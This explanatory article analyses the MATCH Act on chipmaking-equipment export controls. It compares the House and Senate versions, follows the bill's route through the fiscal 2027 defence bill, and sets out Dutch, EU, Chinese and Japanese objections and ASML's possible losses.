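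The Senate bill omits language in the House bill as introduced that covered past ownership and manufacturing at a company's direction, so a factory that SMIC sold years ago would not count. But it keeps the clause on partners, so the risk to Korean chipmakers' factories remains.

The most obvious difference for allied governments is the Senate bill's shorter deadline. If the president signed that bill on 1 January 2027, they would have until 31 May, or 29 August with the one extension it allows. The substitute would give them until 29 August without an extension. The Senate bill's extension would not apply to American equipment, so Lam and Applied Materials could face new controls up to 90 days before their foreign rivals. The Senate bill has no clause against unilateral controls to offset this disadvantage.

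The bill's countrywide controls on American tools apply to equipment "produced in the United States", and it defines an allied supplier country as any country that makes chokepoint equipment and is not a country of concern. Lam has a large factory in Malaysia, and Applied Materials makes tools in Singapore. Read literally, the bill could therefore require talks with both governments about machines that American companies make there, even though existing US rules already cover many of those machines.

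In other ways the Senate bill would be easier for an ally to escape. Under the substitute, officials list the countries that have not matched the US controls, and the Commerce Department must then regulate their companies. Under the Senate bill, the department has that duty only if officials first certify that:

- the country has not adopted the controls
- they have exhausted the available diplomatic channels
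- those channels have failed
- further delay "would materially undermine" US national security

An administration that wanted to avoid a quarrel with the Netherlands could decline to make the last finding. It would be breaching its duty to certify one way or the other, but it would not have to regulate ASML.

But the test for whether an ally has complied requires countrywide controls on "all" chipmaking equipment under the ally's jurisdiction, not just chokepoint equipment. This looks like a drafting mistake that makes the test stricter, and an administration applying it literally could find almost any ally noncompliant.

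This bill has no expiry date, which may matter most in the long run. Officials would have to review the tools and factories every year, and the Commerce Department would have to keep issuing regulations, until Congress changed the law. ChinaTalk's description of export controls carved into stone fits it better than either House text.

### Did the House add it to the defence bill?

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year to set military policy. Because it nearly always becomes law, members try to attach bills that might never get a vote of their own. Baumgartner drafted his amendment in mid-June. Its title refers to Rules Committee Print 119–33. According to the House Rules Committee Democrats' *H.R. 8800* (2026), that print is the text of the House defence bill for fiscal 2027 as the Armed Services Committee approved it. So the committee's text did not already include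 the version of the MATCH Act that Baumgartner was trying to add.

The Rules Committee decides which amendments members may offer on the House floor, and many of those submitted never get there. The House rejected the committee's first plan for the debate, 198 to 224, on 30 June. It accepted a second plan, which allowed 320 amendments, on 21 July and passed the bill the next day, 216 to 212, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026).

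The House probably passed its defence bill without the MATCH Act. American Compass, a conservative think tank, joined Heritage Action and the Foundation for American Innovation in a letter asking House Speaker Mike Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise to include three export control measures in the final bill. The Senate was reportedly planning to include all three, among them the MATCH Act. In describing the Act's progress in the House, American Compass mentions only the committee vote of 22 April. If the full House had since adopted the Act, the groups would have had good reason to mention it.

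This evidence is indirect. The floor list in the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* shows that the House adopted some amendments in bundles by voice vote, so an individual provision could have passed without a separate vote or much publicity. But the amendment's existence is not evidence that the House approved it.

The June text shows that Baumgartner still wanted the narrower version two months after the committee vote. The copy on the House Rules Committee's website keeps the substitute's category of "key semiconductor manufacturing facilities", which suggests that Huawei and Hua Hong stayed off the list of named companies.

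### What happened in the Senate?

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its defence bill, S. 4784, on 10 June by 18 votes to 9, and reported it to the full Senate five days later. A news item of 15 July, which Republican senator Jim Banks republished, cited "multiple sources" as saying that the MATCH Act would be added through a manager's amendment, a package of changes that the senators in charge of a bill assemble for the floor (Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026)). Banks and Democrat Elizabeth Warren had led a group of senators pressing for its inclusion.

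The package also included the AI Overwatch Act, which concerns sales of advanced AI chips to China, and the Chip Security Act, which would make companies track their chips abroad to catch smugglers. According to the item from Banks's office, the package shortened the AI Overwatch Act's ban on selling the most advanced chips from two years to 18 months. Since the negotiators evidently changed that bill, the package's version of the MATCH Act may also differ from S. 4281.

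American Compass calls the negotiators' text "a stronger version" than the one the House committee passed, but doesn't explain how. If the negotiators used S. 4281 with few changes, all the main concessions would be gone. They could also have strengthened the House text in only one or two places, for example by restoring the 150-day deadline. 葉's article of 5 December describes a 150-day deadline in connection with the defence bill, and links to both S. 4281 and S. 4784. That fits a package built on S. 4281, but 葉 may have taken the deadline from S. 4281 itself rather than from the defence bill.

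The package stalled on 14 July, when the Senate voted 50 to 46 to move towards debating the defence bill, short of the 60 votes needed. Democrats opposed the Iran war and the bill's cost, according to the item from Banks's office. The MATCH Act was in a manager's amendment, a planned addition that senators could not adopt until they took up the bill. Several headlines and posts that summer wrongly described the act as already in the bill.

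The Senate had still not taken up the bill by 24 July, the date of the Congressional Research Service's summary. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House-passed bill with the Senate committee's version, which suggests that the full Senate had not passed its own version.

### Where did the bill stand in December?

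The MATCH Act could still become law without a separate Senate vote on the manager's amendment. In several recent years, the leaders of the two Armed Services committees negotiated a final defence bill before the Senate had passed its own version, and both chambers then voted on the result. The three groups wrote to Johnson and Scalise to try to influence such a compromise.

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, said the MATCH Act might not be in the defence bill that Congress hoped to finish before the end of the year, IO+ reported on 8 December. Gallego thought the act was too broad and wanted changes first, which could delay it until 2027. He still expected enough support in Congress to restrict exports of advanced chip technology to China.

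Gallego raised the same complaint that Baumgartner had dealt with in the House in April. The Senate bill covers more tools and more factories than the substitute, so senators who want a narrower bill could copy the substitute's text. However, IO+ does not report which provisions Gallego wanted to change, and he may have meant the restrictions on allies.

The bills will expire if the current Congress does not pass them before it ends on 3 January 2027. Baumgartner and Ricketts would then have to introduce new ones, which could be based on any of the 2026 versions.

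Baumgartner's June text, the latest from the House, keeps the main concessions. It leaves cryogenic etchers off the minimum list, probably leaves Huawei and Hua Hong unnamed, still sets no clear standard for servicing licences, and gives allies 240 days. The Senate bill keeps none of these concessions. None was secure, because the version in the Senate package had the better chance of becoming law in 2026.

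### Why were the Dutch and the EU still opposed?

Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten and trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma had promised to do "everything in their power" to get the bill scrapped, according to IO+. Sjoerdsma had lobbied Congress in June and was due to leave a trade mission in the United Arab Emirates for more talks in Washington on 9 and 10 December.

In November, members of the Dutch parliament backed the government and urged it to resist the bill, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Chinese technology news report citing the Taiwanese outlet Digitimes. The members argued that the bill would badly hurt ASML and the Dutch economy, and that the Netherlands should decide its own policy. Some wanted European measures to protect the company.

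Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, similarly said in the week of 30 November that allies should agree on export controls through consultation rather than impose them on one another. Trade ministers from EU countries also publicly criticised the bill, 葉 reported.

These objections concern the part of the bill that Baumgartner kept in April. Under both House texts and the Senate bill, the United States regulates an ally's companies if the ally does not match the American controls. Moving the deadline from day 150 to day 240 gives the Dutch government longer to decide, but it must still either adopt a policy that Congress wrote or have the Commerce Department apply that policy to ASML directly.

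The bill provides for the consultation that Šefčovič asked for. The Senate bill describes a diplomatic agreement as "the best and most sustainable path to alignment" and directs officials to consider positive incentives for allies. But the talks would have a deadline and a penalty for failing to agree, and a government that rejects American jurisdiction on principle has little reason to be satisfied with better terms under it.

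European governments also had trouble finding someone to negotiate with. According to 葉, a senior European official told reporters that when the EU raised its concerns, the White House replied only that the bill was an initiative of Congress. This fits the administration's lack of a public position earlier in the year. Sjoerdsma therefore had to win over individual members of Congress, who have less to gain from good relations with The Hague than a president does.

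ASML objected on other grounds, calling the bill a terrible idea and arguing that cutting China off would speed up the development of Chinese machines, 快科技 reported. That objection applies to the countrywide control on immersion DUV machines, which also survived the April changes. But China was already funding its own toolmakers' efforts to catch up, and ASML has an obvious interest in making this argument.

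### What did China and Japan say?

China's objections hardly changed between April and July. Its commerce ministry warned in the spring about disruption to supply chains. After reports that the Senate would add the three chip bills to its defence bill, embassy spokesman Liu Chang warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to the same supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Liu said the United States should stop "blocking and hobbling Chinese companies".

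No narrowing of the tool list would meet that objection, because the purpose of the bill is to restrict Chinese chipmakers. Liu also said that Beijing would "firmly reject" putting "negative content about China" into the legislation. One April change relates to this, as the substitute had removed the statement accusing 15 Chinese companies by name. The Senate bill still contains such a statement, which names SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei and Hua Hong but not the ten toolmakers.

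Japan's government has been much quieter than the Dutch government. It declined to comment publicly in April, and the December reports from IO+ and 葉 mention the risk to Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon but don't describe any protest by the government. Japan may still oppose the bill but have preferred to complain privately or let the Netherlands take the lead.

The three Japanese companies also have different amounts at stake. The April concessions helped Tokyo Electron, but the Senate bill would remove that benefit. Nikon makes immersion machines, and the concessions on those helped it no more than they helped ASML. Canon makes no immersion machines, so the control on them would not affect it. It could still lose sales to listed facilities, and the Senate bill would list more of them.

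### How much could ASML lose?

In October, IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reported that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales were at risk, based on reporting by the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*. It gave that figure while describing the bill as barring the company from selling or servicing chip machines in China.

The $9 billion figure is close to what ASML would lose in a year if it lost the whole Chinese market. China accounted for about a fifth of the company's revenue in 2026, and $9 billion is a fifth of $45 billion, which is somewhat more than ASML's worldwide revenue in 2025. The figure is therefore best read as an upper limit for one year. Under the substitute, ASML could keep selling dry DUV machines to unlisted factories, supplying existing foreign-owned factories, and applying for licences to service its machines. The Senate bill would leave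 ASML with less business in China, but still some.

JPMorgan gave a lower estimate, expecting the controls to reduce ASML's forecast revenue for 2028 by 10 percent, according to 葉. If China would otherwise provide a fifth of revenue that year, that would mean losing about half of the Chinese business. This estimate seems more realistic for a law with exemptions, and 2028 would be the first full year of controls if the bill passed early in 2027. Neither estimate separates the House text from the Senate one, although their effects on servicing income could differ greatly. Under the Senate bill, ASML could lose new sales and also the income from maintaining most of the many machines it has installed in China.

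### How did supporters reply?

In December, according to 葉, Senator Pete Ricketts was still arguing that the United States had to keep advanced chipmaking equipment out of China to stop it from building its own chip industry. In its announcement of 2 April, his office had described the bill as protecting American workers, innovation and security "for the long haul". On this view, the restrictions are worth the lost sales to China, and ASML's losses are no reason to change the bill.

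In their letter to the House leaders, the conservative groups responded to those who thought existing controls were enough. The groups wrote that the controls had brought "extraordinary benefits" but might "prove entirely inadequate" unless Congress strengthened them against Chinese evasion. They listed gaps between American and allied rules among the weaknesses to fix.

None of this directly answers the Dutch argument about sovereignty. The sponsors argue that an ally can keep American regulators away from its companies by adopting equivalent controls itself. The Dutch government objects to having to adopt them on those terms. Baumgartner's changes in April showed that the two sides could compromise on tools, servicing or timing. But the sponsors rely on the threat to foreign companies to make allies act, and they gave no sign in 2026 of being willing to drop it.
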